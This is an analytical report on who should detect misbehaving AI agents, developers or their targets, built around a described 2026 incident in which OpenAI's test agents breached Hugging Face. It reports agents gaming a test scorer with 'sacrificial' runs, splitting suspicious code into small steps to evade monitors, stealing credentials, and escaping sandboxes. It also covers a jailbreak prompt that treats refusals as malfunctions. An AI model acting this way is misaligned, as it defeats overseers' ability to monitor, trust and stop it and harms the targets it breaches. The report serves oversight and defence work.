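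Mitiga's *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* scores Mitiga's own platform against a model of the attack. Mitiga chose the four criteria, built the model and graded the result, so a customer learns little from the score. Some claims also become more impressive when others repeat them. Cardiet, who works for the security firm Vectra AI, says Hugging Face's AI-assisted reconstruction took about an hour, whereas Hugging Face said only that it took hours instead of days.

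Hatagale suggests a better test, in which a company replays the record of the July attack, notes which action first sets off an alarm, and checks whether the same alarm also goes off during ordinary work. His firm sells security testing, but the proposal is sound because it measures false alarms as well as detection. The test would also make companies easy to compare, since an alarm at action 400 is better than one at action 11,000. An outsider should run the test, using variations the company has not seen, to make the result convincing.

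### When a defender's model refuses

The hosted models refused to help Hugging Face investigate the intrusion because the work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. Such a request can read the same whether it comes from someone investigating an attack or preparing one. The refusals came after the first detection, but they could have delayed finding out which credentials the agents had stolen, and a stolen credential works until someone replaces it.

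Hugging Face ran a compressed version of the replacement, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The agents had left a key to their disguised data in the logs. With the model's help, staff used the key to recover stolen secrets that a simple search had missed. Because the model ran in-house, they did not have to send the attack data or the credentials outside the company.

Hugging Face wrote that it was sharing its experience with the providers and was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. According to Cardiet, OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, which offers looser filters for legitimate security work. This could solve the problem for companies that join before an attack, but it would help companies much less if they had to apply during one.

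Providers need some kind of vetting. The model instructions Symantec captured described reading other people's keys and configuration files as ordinary development work. If a filter accepted anyone who claimed to be a developer or an investigator, attackers would claim to be one.

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that security teams test their AI tools on real malicious material before they need them, and keep a local model as an alternative. Hugging Face gives similar advice. The advice is good for a company with the right staff and machines, but Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, so it was unusually well prepared to follow it.

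### Targets with no security staff

A volunteer who maintains a software project can do little of this. They have no security team, nobody to tune the alerts and probably no spare hardware for a large model. They do know the project well. That knowledge was enough to stop the malicious change in AISI's exercise, but only because someone had the time and patience to read a stranger's code. An agent can send malicious changes to many projects with very little effort.

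A shared platform can see an agent's activity across all the projects it hosts. Over about five days, hackerbot-claw made 26 contributions and comments across nine projects belonging to six organisations. Each project received about three on average, while GitHub hosted all 26. If one project reported the account as malicious, GitHub could check the account's other activity and warn the remaining projects, even if they had noticed nothing. A package registry can similarly protect everyone who downloads from it by removing a malicious package, as PyPI did with Claude's.

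Platforms can also protect people who never read an alert by making the safest settings the default. The GitHub rules that contained the attack on Datadog work whether or not a model recognises the code as malicious, but somebody at Datadog had to know about them and switch them on. Similarly, the July agents got their base through a cloud customer's program that required no login. Cloud hosts could require one unless the customer deliberately turned it off.

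Such measures also harm legitimate users. When RubyGems closed registration in May to stop the flood of packages, honest newcomers had to wait four days. Automatic bans would also hit some innocent accounts, and volunteers would struggle to spend days on an appeal. A platform can reduce this harm by at first restricting only the risky action, such as publishing a package from a new account, and having a person review the case.

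Many small targets, such as DSEWiki, do not belong to a platform that watches for abuse. The first to notice misbehaviour on such a site will probably be the organisation running the agents, if it is monitoring them, or a researcher who happens to find the traces months later.

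## The case for relying mainly on the developer

A dormant site like DSEWiki needs somebody else to notice what agents are doing to it, and the organisation running the agents is usually the only candidate. This point extends to an argument for making the developer the main line of detection everywhere:

1. The developer can notice misbehaviour earlier, before anything leaves its systems.
2. It can read the agents' reasoning and compare all their runs, so it can tell a pattern from an accident.
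3. It can stop every copy of an agent at once, while a target can only shut its own door.
4. Developers are few and targets are many.
5. The developer creates the risk and can reduce it most cheaply.

This list of premises is a reconstruction, because nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. People who made parts of the case in 2026 mostly defended one premise at a time. Accepting all five premises would not imply that targets can relax their defences. OpenAI, itself a developer, urges organisations in every industry to prepare for attacks by persistent, coordinated agents.

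### 1. The developer can notice earlier

According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents first wrote a file of their own in the software store on 20 April 2026. Their first contact with Hugging Face that OpenAI reports came 23 days later, on 13 May. One stray file is weak evidence, but Hugging Face had none during those 23 days. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective told Reuters (carried by The Straits Times) that the May probing was a "clear warning sign" that could have helped prevent the July breach.

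The developer may still have this head start when agents have internet access from the beginning, as they did in AISI's exercise and, by mistake, in Anthropic's tests. There is then no escape to notice, but the developer can send the agents' requests through a service it controls. OpenAI had one, called WebCache, and some of the agents' activity in May went through it. On 26 May WebCache logged agents writing a file to Hugging Face at 20:04, 45 minutes before they set up their first relay program there. An agent in training presumably has little need to write to strangers' websites, so OpenAI could have held such requests for approval without disrupting much work.

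A more serious objection is that in 2026 developers could see more than the targets but did not always look promptly. OpenAI missed its warnings for weeks, and Anthropic had evidence of its earliest incident for at least 85 days before anyone looked.

A defender of the premise can reply that these failures had causes a developer can fix. Monitors were off, and different groups at OpenAI each saw part of the problem. OpenAI now says that misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. Its new procedure is supposed to settle in advance which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join in, and who may pause work or notify outsiders. When the operator was watching, as at AISI in July and OpenAI in September, staff responded quickly. The premise is therefore true of a developer that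 keeps its monitors on and assigns somebody to act on their alerts.

### 2. The developer can tell a pattern from an accident

Monitoring a model's reasoning "can be far more effective" than monitoring only its actions and outputs, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). This advantage will shrink if models' reasoning becomes harder to read. The developer can also compare many runs, and some of that advantage would remain.

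In July, the agents tried to find out how the test's scorer worked by recruiting what METR and Redwood Research call "sacrificial" agents, which deliberately ended their runs to trigger a signal that would tell the others about the scorer. Anyone who saw only the result of such a run could easily have mistaken it for an ordinary failure, but the other runs and the message board could have shown that it was an experiment.

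The steps within a run can also look harmless on their own. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI coding agent that built suspicious code in small steps so that none looked obviously problematic. A monitor would have to see the whole session to tell what the steps added up to.

A target can also find patterns in its own records, but it can't compare its visitors with those of other targets. Within hours of one agent discovering a way to extract files from Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were using it, and Hugging Face's records showed the repetition. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents were active at RubyGems, Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare portal, each of which could see only what happened on its own systems. OpenAI had the records to connect this activity, but it was outside researchers who connected RubyGems and DSEWiki.

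OpenAI failed here mostly because its monitoring coverage was incomplete. Its monitor covered more than 99.9% of its employees' coding traffic, but its chain-of-thought monitors covered none of the July hacking tests. High coverage of one kind of work doesn't show that other kinds are covered. OpenAI's records also showed the rise in probing during training, but nobody looked for it until after the break-in.

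Reading all of an agent's interactions also raises a privacy problem. OpenAI limits this by showing people only the interactions that appear problematic. Such monitoring is easier to justify for employees using company systems than for customers doing confidential work, so the argument for relying on the developer is stronger for its own agents than for those its customers run.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious cases investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The investigators would try to establish what motives drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives, which a target could not work out from its own logs.

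### 3. The developer can stop every copy

Hugging Face ended the attack against it by locking the agents out on 13 July, but the hacking tests at OpenAI went on for another six days. On 20 July, OpenAI took two steps that no target could have taken. It blocked the test from running anywhere in the company and cut off outbound network access for the sandboxes in its research environment.

Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want to make this ability a legal requirement. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies building the most advanced models to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down in an imminent or catastrophic emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). That requirement would do little unless developers also had a duty to monitor their agents.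 OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time in July, but it didn't because it had not recognised what its agents were doing.

The means of stopping a model must cover tests as well as products. The Economist's *Who let the bots out?* (2026) points out that the break-ins happened during the kind of test that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had wanted laboratories to use to decide whether to release a model. Withholding a model from the public would therefore not have protected Hugging Face.

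OpenAI also did not manage to stop every copy at once. By 23 July, staff had locked down the parameters of the family of models mainly responsible and reported that all work with it had stopped. But the version they had overlooked stayed in light use until 29 July, nine days after the company-wide block on the test. To stop everything, a developer needs an accurate list of what is running and where.

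Agents might one day keep themselves off that list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployments", groups of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had access to the agents' raw reasoning. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. It expected the second conclusion to weaken substantially within months. These findings make monitoring by the developer more urgent, because a rogue deployment on the developer's own machines may have no outside target to notice it. However, the developer's ability to stop every copy may not last.

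Stopping the agents would not undo what they had already done. In July they put a small program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Even if OpenAI had shut down every agent, the program could have remained, and Hugging Face would still have had to remove it and replace the stolen credentials.

### 4. Developers are few and targets are many

No published source seems to make this premise in numerical form, so the figures here are invented. Suppose an agent attacks 100 targets, each of which has a 95% chance of stopping it, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 succeed is

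0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

If an agent attacks 100 targets, at least one will almost certainly be breached, even if each has a good defence. For a 95% chance that none is breached, each target would need to stop the attack about 99.95% of the time. Few small organisations could come close to that. The agent's developer might stop the whole campaign with a single correct alert.

But the same arithmetic applies to developers. If five developers each have one such campaign to catch, and each catches it 90% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is

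0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, or about 59%

There is thus a 41% chance that at least one campaign gets through. The chance of catching everything depends on how many times detection has to work rather than how many companies are doing it, so the small number of developers is less reassuring when each has several bad episodes a year. With ten episodes each, there are 50 to catch, and the chance of catching them all is about 0.5%, slightly lower than for the 100 targets.

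The choice between the two approaches also depends on what one is trying to minimise. The table compares them for a single campaign against 100 targets, under the extreme assumption that every target is compromised if only the developer is trying to detect the campaign and misses it.

| | Only the targets detect | Only the developer detects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 95% at each target | 90% for the whole campaign |
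| Chance that no target is breached | about 0.6% | 90% |
| Average number of targets breached | 5 | 10 |
| When detection fails | rarely more than 10 breached | all 100 breached |

Monitoring by the developer is far more likely to prevent every breach, but it allows more breaches on average than defences at the targets. The developer would have to catch 95% of campaigns to match the targets' average. A society that can tolerate scattered small breaches but not a single enormous one might therefore prefer to rely more on the targets' defences, even though there are many targets.

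The independence assumption is doubtful for both targets and developers. Many targets use the same software, so one flaw can give agents access to many of them, and the July agents shared successful methods with one another within hours. Because targets tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than if they were independent, but many may also fail at once. Developers may also use similar monitors with similar blind spots.

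One reason to rely mainly on developers is that there are few enough of them for outsiders to inspect. METR's pilot covered four of the largest within one assessment window of about a month, which would not be feasible for every organisation that an agent might attack. METR wants regular assessments of this kind across the industry. However, the pilot let companies withdraw silently before approving any non-public information for publication, and METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Such inspections give limited assurance while developers can opt out.

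### 5. The developer can reduce the risk most cheaply

This premise borrows from the economics of accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should aim to minimise a total:

total cost = harm from accidents + cost of avoiding them

The practical rule is to find the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and make it legally responsible. Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, criticises much of Calabresi's book but calls this simplification justifiably influential. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Calabresi favoured strict liability for this party, so it pays for the harm whether or not it was careless.

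Suppose, with invented figures again, that misbehaving agents would do $200 million of harm a year. A developer could prevent it by spending $20 million on monitoring, or 100 targets could prevent it by spending $1 million each, for a total of $100 million. The developer should be responsible because it can prevent the harm for less. If it had to pay for the harm, it would have a strong reason to buy the monitoring.

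The answer can change if the targets already have most of the defences they need. They have to keep out criminals anyway, so only the extra spending to defend against agents counts. If that were $100,000 per target, the targets' total would be $10 million, and they could prevent the harm for less than the developer. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing its agents use, which gives some idea of the developer's costs. There seems to be no similar estimate for targets.

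Existing research supports the premise less directly than it first appears. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find that AI developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost, and that operators can do less to prevent it as models become more autonomous. But an operator here is a business that uses a model, not a third party whose systems the model attacks. The finding therefore helps to choose between a developer and its customer. In July, OpenAI was both developer and operator, and the choice was between OpenAI and Hugging Face.

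Posner mainly criticised Calabresi for condemning the existing negligence system from first principles, without studying how it worked. The same criticism could be made of anyone who declares developers the cheapest avoiders without comparing costs. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) offers a version of the test that needs fewer figures, which looks for the party best suited to weigh the costs and benefits of avoiding an accident. This version points more clearly to the developer, which knows what its agents are doing and what it would cost to watch them, while a target often does not know that the agents exist.

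Many who want developers to take responsibility point out that developers created the risk. The Economist argues that developers should answer for their agents, and cites Gabe Weil of the Institute for Law and AI, who would hold them strictly liable, much as the law does keepers of wild animals. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) criticises OpenAI for taking so little responsibility and calls for stronger federal oversight. In August, 15 state attorneys general pressed OpenAI to release more details of the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

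Mitchell, an expert interviewed by Scientific American, objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it can hide the human decisions that made the incidents possible. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly warns that if liability depended mainly on blame, the companies that design and operate agents could escape it by pointing to the agents' autonomy. The paper suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. On both counts, OpenAI is a better candidate for liability than a volunteer with a small software project, though the difference is smaller when the target is a large bank.

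Developers create the risk, but that doesn't mean they can remove it cheaply. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that laboratories have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models from misbehaving and still can't. If he is right, developers cannot simply train the problem away. The case for relying mainly on them then depends on the cost of monitoring and containment, both of which they can improve even while their models remain unreliable.

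*Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) applies the cheapest-cost-avoider rule to cases where one party's care makes the other's unnecessary, as when either of two barges can change course to avoid a collision. Developers and targets are only partly in this position, because Hugging Face still has to defend itself against everyone else, however well OpenAI watches its agents. The rule can therefore justify asking developers to pay for most of the extra protection against their own agents, but not asking targets to give up their defences.

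Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also show how liability can fail when neither party knows which of them a court will later judge to be the cheaper avoider, a problem they call the "tragedy of common safety". Suppose a breach would cost $100 million, either party could prevent it for $60 million, and each thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay for the breach. Neither will spend $60 million to avoid an expected liability of $50 million, so the breach happens, although preventing it would have saved society $40 million. The problem arises because a party that takes care bears the full cost, while both parties benefit.

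Making the developer strictly liable in advance would remove the uncertainty about who pays. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) mentions a proposal to make developers strictly and exclusively liable, but only up to a limit and for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa prefer regulation that imposes a fine for failing to take the required care, whether or not an accident follows. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have faced a fine for running the July tests without chain-of-thought monitors even if its agents had never left the sandbox. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa assume an ideal regulator, though, and set aside the danger that companies will capture a real one.

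Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would also impose a duty that does not depend on a lawsuit. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report security breaches, safety incidents and dangerous capabilities to the US Commerce Department within seven days. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken over its software store. If that had been a reportable incident, and the seven days had run from its discovery, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents entered Hugging Face.

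## The case for relying mainly on the target

A reporting duty like the one in Moran's bill can only work if a developer knows what its agents are doing. A criminal who downloads a model and runs it on his own computer has no developer watching him, so only the systems he attacks, or an intermediary on the way, can notice. This is the first of four premises in an argument for making targets the main line of detection:

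1. Some agents have no developer watching them.
2. Targets have to defend themselves against those agents anyway, and the same defences also work against a developer's misbehaving agent.
3. A target doesn't have to work out what an agent intends, because unauthorised access is enough.
4. A developer that finds its own agent at fault pays for saying so, while others get most of the benefit.

### 1. Some agents have no developer watching them

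A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't take them back. As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors. Refusals did little to hinder AISI's own testers. One of the two open models they tested, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task but usually complied when they asked again.

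How much this matters depends on how capable the open models are. In July 2026, AISI compared them with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

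Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a running collection of analyses called *Open-weight models*. On 16 October it put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the gap has not necessarily grown since July.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a similar finding for a newer open model. Kimi K3 did beat GLM-5.2, however, and its safeguards did not block offensive work. The gap in ability can be large while the gap in months is short because closed models improved unusually fast in April 2026. AISI doesn't claim that open models will make the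 same jump on schedule. It also tested models on simulated networks that nobody was defending, so its results don't measure how well either kind of model avoids detection.

Less capable models can still do a lot of damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent, running on the open-weight model DeepSeek Flash, that spent more than two weeks attacking a telecommunications provider and 13 organisations it hosted. The operator checked in occasionally and mostly sent short messages such as "Go on". A prompt of about 78,000 characters told the model to treat any refusal as a malfunction, and the transcripts contain no refusals. Researchers at Malbear Labs found the campaign because the operator had left the agent's working files exposed on the internet. The agent reported reaching millions of patient records, but Malbear does not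 say whether it checked this with any of the victims.

The premise is weaker for attackers who steal access to a hosted model, because the provider still receives every request. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that such thieves have run up charges of more than $100,000 in a day on their victims' accounts, and that underground shops resell the access. In one case, a network of hijacked computers sent millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the leaked credentials. A day is plenty of time for an intrusion like the one in July, but the provider could at least cut off access.

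| How the attacker runs the model | Who else could see its requests | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight copy on the attacker's own machines | Nobody | Nothing |
| Somebody else's self-hosted model, hijacked | The owner of the machine | Close the access |
| A stolen account on a hosted model | The provider, who sees them as an honest customer's requests | Revoke the credentials, block the requests |

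No developer can see the requests when attackers use an open-weight copy or hijack a self-hosted model. If the copy runs on the attacker's own machines, only the attacker can see them, and such attacks are likely to become more common. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) found that the method of an espionage group the company had exposed a year earlier had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic could presumably investigate these attackers because many of them used its models. But free software now supplies much of what is needed to turn a model into an attacking agent, and attackers who run their own copies can download it too.

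### 2. Targets have to defend themselves anyway

OpenAI expects hostile groups to copy and refine the kind of agent collective that attacked Hugging Face, and calls such attacks a credible near-term threat. Simpler versions are already in use. In November the FBI warned that attackers had been using an AI hacking tool called ARTEX against banks, government bodies, energy companies and others since at least August, according to Help Net Security. Google also found a server running a group of agents that compared versions of popular web software from before and after a security update, identified the flaw it had fixed, and wrote and launched an attack on that flaw with no human involved.

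Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 targets each face 50 attacks a year from hostile agents and one from a developer's misbehaving agent. If the targets' defences stop 80% of all attacks, they prevent 4,000 hostile attacks and 80 of the 100 attacks by the developer's agents. Monitoring by the developer that catches 90% of its misbehaving agents would prevent 90 attacks if the targets had no defences, but only 18 of the 20 that get past the defences if they did. The targets have to buy defences against hostile agents anyway, so they get most of their protection against the developer's agents at no extra cost.

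This calculation assumes that defences work equally well against both kinds of agent, which is doubtful. If open models are about half a year behind those in a leading laboratory, a target that keeps up with criminals may be equally far behind the laboratory's agents. The model that led the July attack was an internal one that no criminal could rent. If targets stopped only 30% of misbehaving agents, the developer's monitoring would prevent 63 further attacks instead of 18.

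Misbehaving agents also go to places that criminals have little reason to visit. OpenAI's agents looked for a protein database, council agendas and somewhere to leave notes. The owner of a dormant wiki is unlikely to have protected it against criminals in a way that would also have stopped such agents.

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that shared defences which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

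The attack on the telecommunications provider partly supports both Papadatos and Delangue. As Papadatos would expect, the agent wrote a replacement when security software blocked one of its tools. But it also got into two systems through flaws catalogued in 2013 and 2020. Updating or replacing that old software would have closed those routes to every attacker, which fits Delangue's view.

Even installing updates promptly has limits as a defence. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. A target can't install an update that has not been released, so until then its safety depends on the software's maker.

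### 3. Unauthorised access is enough

Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* argues that it hardly matters to defenders whether an intruder is an attacker, an autonomous agent or an experiment, since "the attack path exists either way". Cynet sells security products, but the July attack supports its point. Hugging Face locked the agents out without knowing whose they were. Its later theory about their motive was apparently wrong, but neither that error nor its ignorance of who owned the agents would have made the lockout less effective.

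However, a target still has to work out what is unauthorised, which is harder when an intruder has valid credentials. On 10 July, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access to the site. Judging whether an account is being used by its owner is easier than judging what an agent intends, but the target can still get it wrong.

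The response also depends heavily on knowing who is responsible. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, which was a sensible step against an unknown attacker. If it had known that the agents were OpenAI's, a phone call to the company could have stopped the tests days earlier.

A bigger objection is that a target often detects an intruder only after it has got in. By the time Hugging Face ended the July attack, agents had run commands on 41 of its data-processing machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Failed logins and blocked commands can give an earlier warning, but a block achieves little by itself. In the telecommunications case, security software stopped at least two of the agent's steps, and the campaign still lasted more than two weeks. A block leads to detection only if somebody sees it and asks what else the intruder is doing.

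Late detection is still useful if it comes before the worst harm. On 13 July, agents modified one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and drafted a change for its staff to accept. The draft was closed and never reached a product, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models that other companies download from it. Its detection may not fully explain why the harm was limited, because the agents may not have been trying to do more. But an intruder trying to spread malicious software could have done much more harm with the same access, and locking it out could have protected many of Hugging Face's users.

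Targets may have an advantage for now because attackers' agents are noisy. Google's analysts write that current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. They expect the tools to become stealthier. If they are right, targets will tend to detect attacks later unless defences improve too.

### 4. The developer pays for owning up

A developer that reports a break-in by its own agent can expect bad publicity, questions from regulators and perhaps a lawsuit. The target learns which credentials to replace, and other companies learn what to look for. A developer that cared only about its own interests would therefore speak up only if

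cost of disclosure < own benefit from disclosure + chance of being found out × cost of being found out

Suppose that disclosure would cost the developer $10 million and bring it $2 million in benefits, while being found out later would cost it $20 million. If the chance of being found out is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $4 million, made up of the $2 million in lost benefits and 10% of the $20 million. That is less than the cost of disclosure, so the developer stays silent, however much others would gain from knowing. If the chance is 50%, the expected cost of silence rises to $12 million and the developer discloses. Good records at the target can raise the chance of being found out. OpenAI's network name was in Hugging Face's evidence, so OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by saying nothing.

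The same incentives may discourage a developer from looking for misbehaviour, because it can't disclose what it hasn't found. But developers also have selfish reasons to monitor. Their own agents could attack them, as OpenAI's did on 19 July, and they need to know whether a model passed a test by cheating. So the incentive to keep quiet is a stronger reason to doubt that developers will report misbehaviour than to doubt that they will notice it.

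Developers also don't always follow the incentive. Anthropic searched its own records and reported break-ins that neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's disclosure, because Hugging Face had already made that intrusion public. But a developer that found something similar and kept quiet would not appear in the public record, so these few cases can't show how often developers report what they find.

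### The precedent of denial-of-service attacks

Network security researchers had a similar argument about distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines, often hijacked, send a service so much traffic that its real users can't get through. *A Taxonomy of DDoS Attack and DDoS Defense Mechanisms* (Mirkovic and Reiher, 2004) classed defences by whether they sat in the network the traffic came from, an intermediate network or the victim's network. Most were in the victim's network, because the victim suffered the most and so was the most willing to pay. Defences at the source were desirable, but few networks had much reason to install them because it was unclear who would pay for them.

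Every packet of data carries a sender's address, which an attacker can forge. An internet provider knows which addresses its customers may legitimately use, so a fairly simple measure at the source was to discard packets with any other. Ferguson and Senie (2000), in *Network Ingress Filtering*, urged all providers to do this. Filtering would not stop floods sent from genuine addresses, but it would make their source easier to trace. It also protects the provider that does it, as Baker and Savola (2004) added in *Ingress Filtering for Multihomed Networks*, but most of the benefit still goes to other people's networks.

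Adoption was patchy. *Martians Among Us* (2025) cites a study of a large European internet exchange, where networks pass traffic to one another. The study found that 72% of the exchange's members sent packets with invalid source addresses, and concluded that most did not filter their outgoing traffic. The figure counts networks, not packets, so it doesn't mean that most of the traffic was forged. But it suggests that recommending a measure is not enough when those who have to implement it get little of the benefit.

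The precedent explains why defences may end up at the target, but it doesn't show that they should be there. Mirkovic and Reiher thought victims alone could handle very few kinds of attack. They wanted a response at many points on the internet, and thought lawmakers might eventually have to address who pays for it.

The comparison also fails in an important way when the agents belong to a laboratory. Forged addresses hid the attacking machines, and the owners of hijacked computers often didn't know they were taking part. Mirkovic and Reiher noted that nobody could enforce liability for attack traffic without a reliable way to identify its source. OpenAI had records of its agents' runs. It also chose their tasks and decided which safeguards to leave off, whereas an internet provider only carries its customers' traffic. Once OpenAI looked in the right place, it could match its evidence with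 Hugging Face's within a day.

A few large companies that keep good records are much easier to hold to account than thousands of networks. A legislature could require these companies to report serious incidents and fine them heavily for hiding one. The comparison with denial-of-service attacks fits agents on downloaded models much better, because their operators can hide and nobody else has records of what the agents did.

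### Who should pay

After the July attack, an expert said in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, "What happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside of them." Relying mainly on targets would make those outsiders pay for protection against a risk created by tests they did not choose to run. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists, and it had far more expertise than most companies have.

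This is a good objection to making targets bear the cost, but a weaker objection to relying on them to notice intrusions. If a laboratory's agent breaks in, the laboratory can pay for the investigation and repairs, and it can help to fund defences beforehand. This is consistent with making the cheapest cost avoider pay. If a criminal uses a downloaded model, often nobody can be made to pay, and the target is in much the same position as other crime victims. The model's publisher could be asked to contribute, since it chose to give up control. But defenders also depend on open models, as Hugging Face did, and a large charge might leave them with fewer to use.

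Compensation does little for the weakest targets, because they can't claim it until they notice the break-in and find out whose agent it was. Weaker targets were also at a disadvantage against denial-of-service attacks. Mirkovic and Reiher wrote that buying enough spare capacity to absorb a flood often worked "for those who can afford the costs". They also described defences in intermediate networks, where one network could protect many victims, perhaps for a fee. A cloud host or package registry could do the same for small maintainers, with money from AI developers. It could not replace a hospital's outdated software or watch every old website, so some targets would remain poorly protected.

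### What the premises support

The first premise is enough to show that targets need their own defences, since better monitoring at OpenAI would not have helped the telecommunications provider. The second premise supports relying on those defences against laboratory agents only to the extent that targets can keep up with those agents, and many can't. The third explains how a target can act without knowing who the intruder is, but not how the target could detect an agent before it arrives.

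The fourth argument is a reason to distrust a developer's silence, which outsiders can check only if targets keep good records, but it does not justify the developer in ending its own monitoring. A developer that relaxed its monitoring because targets must defend themselves anyway would lose the earliest warning about the agents that targets are least prepared to stop.

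## How to design layers that do not fail together

Neither monitoring by the developer nor defences at the target will catch every attack, so it makes sense to use both. An attack then does harm only if it gets past every safeguard. But two safeguards that miss the same attacks protect little better than one, however good each is.

### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer misses 10% of attacks and the target misses 20%. If the misses are independent, an attack that gets past the developer is no more likely than any other to get past the target. The share that both miss is then

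0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat both sides for a shared reason, perhaps because both use the same language model to sort their alerts. This is a common-cause failure. Each side misses as many attacks as before, but the misses overlap more. Out of 1,000 attacks:

1. The shared weakness lets 50 past both sides.
2. Of the other 950, the developer misses 50 (making 100 in all), or about 5.3%, and the target misses 150 (making 200), or about 15.8%.
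3. If those misses are independent, both sides miss 950 × 5.3% × 15.8%, or about 8.
4. Both sides therefore miss about 58 of the 1,000, or 5.8%.

In general, if the developer misses a share d of attacks, the target misses a share t, and a share c defeats both for a common reason, then

share that both miss = c + (d − c) × (t − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Nearly three times as many attacks get through as simple multiplication predicts. Better monitoring by the developer would hardly help, because the 50 shared cases would still get through even if the developer caught everything else. If the two sides instead removed the shared weakness, so that those 50 became no harder to catch than the rest, only about 8 in 1,000 attacks would get through.

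Suppose a third layer, an intermediary, misses half of all attacks. If it has the same weakness as the other layers, about 54 of the 58 attacks still get through. If its misses are independent of theirs, the number falls to 29. A mediocre safeguard can therefore be worth adding if it works differently from the existing ones.

### Evidence from separately written programs

Engineers have tried to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking a majority vote. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program had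 to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Twenty-three of the programs each passed more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed.

The students had not copied one another, but some had made the same mistakes. For example, they had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the same angle. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Some attacks are probably also harder for every layer to detect. For example, an agent that uses a valid credential in a plausible way is hard to spot in both the developer's records and the target's.

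Results for particular pairs of programs are useful for choosing a backup. Program 25 failed only 97 of a million tests, but program 3, written at the other university, also failed 94 of those 97. Program 24 failed 260 tests, but none that program 3 failed. Program 24 would therefore have been a much better backup for program 3, although it was less reliable than program 25.

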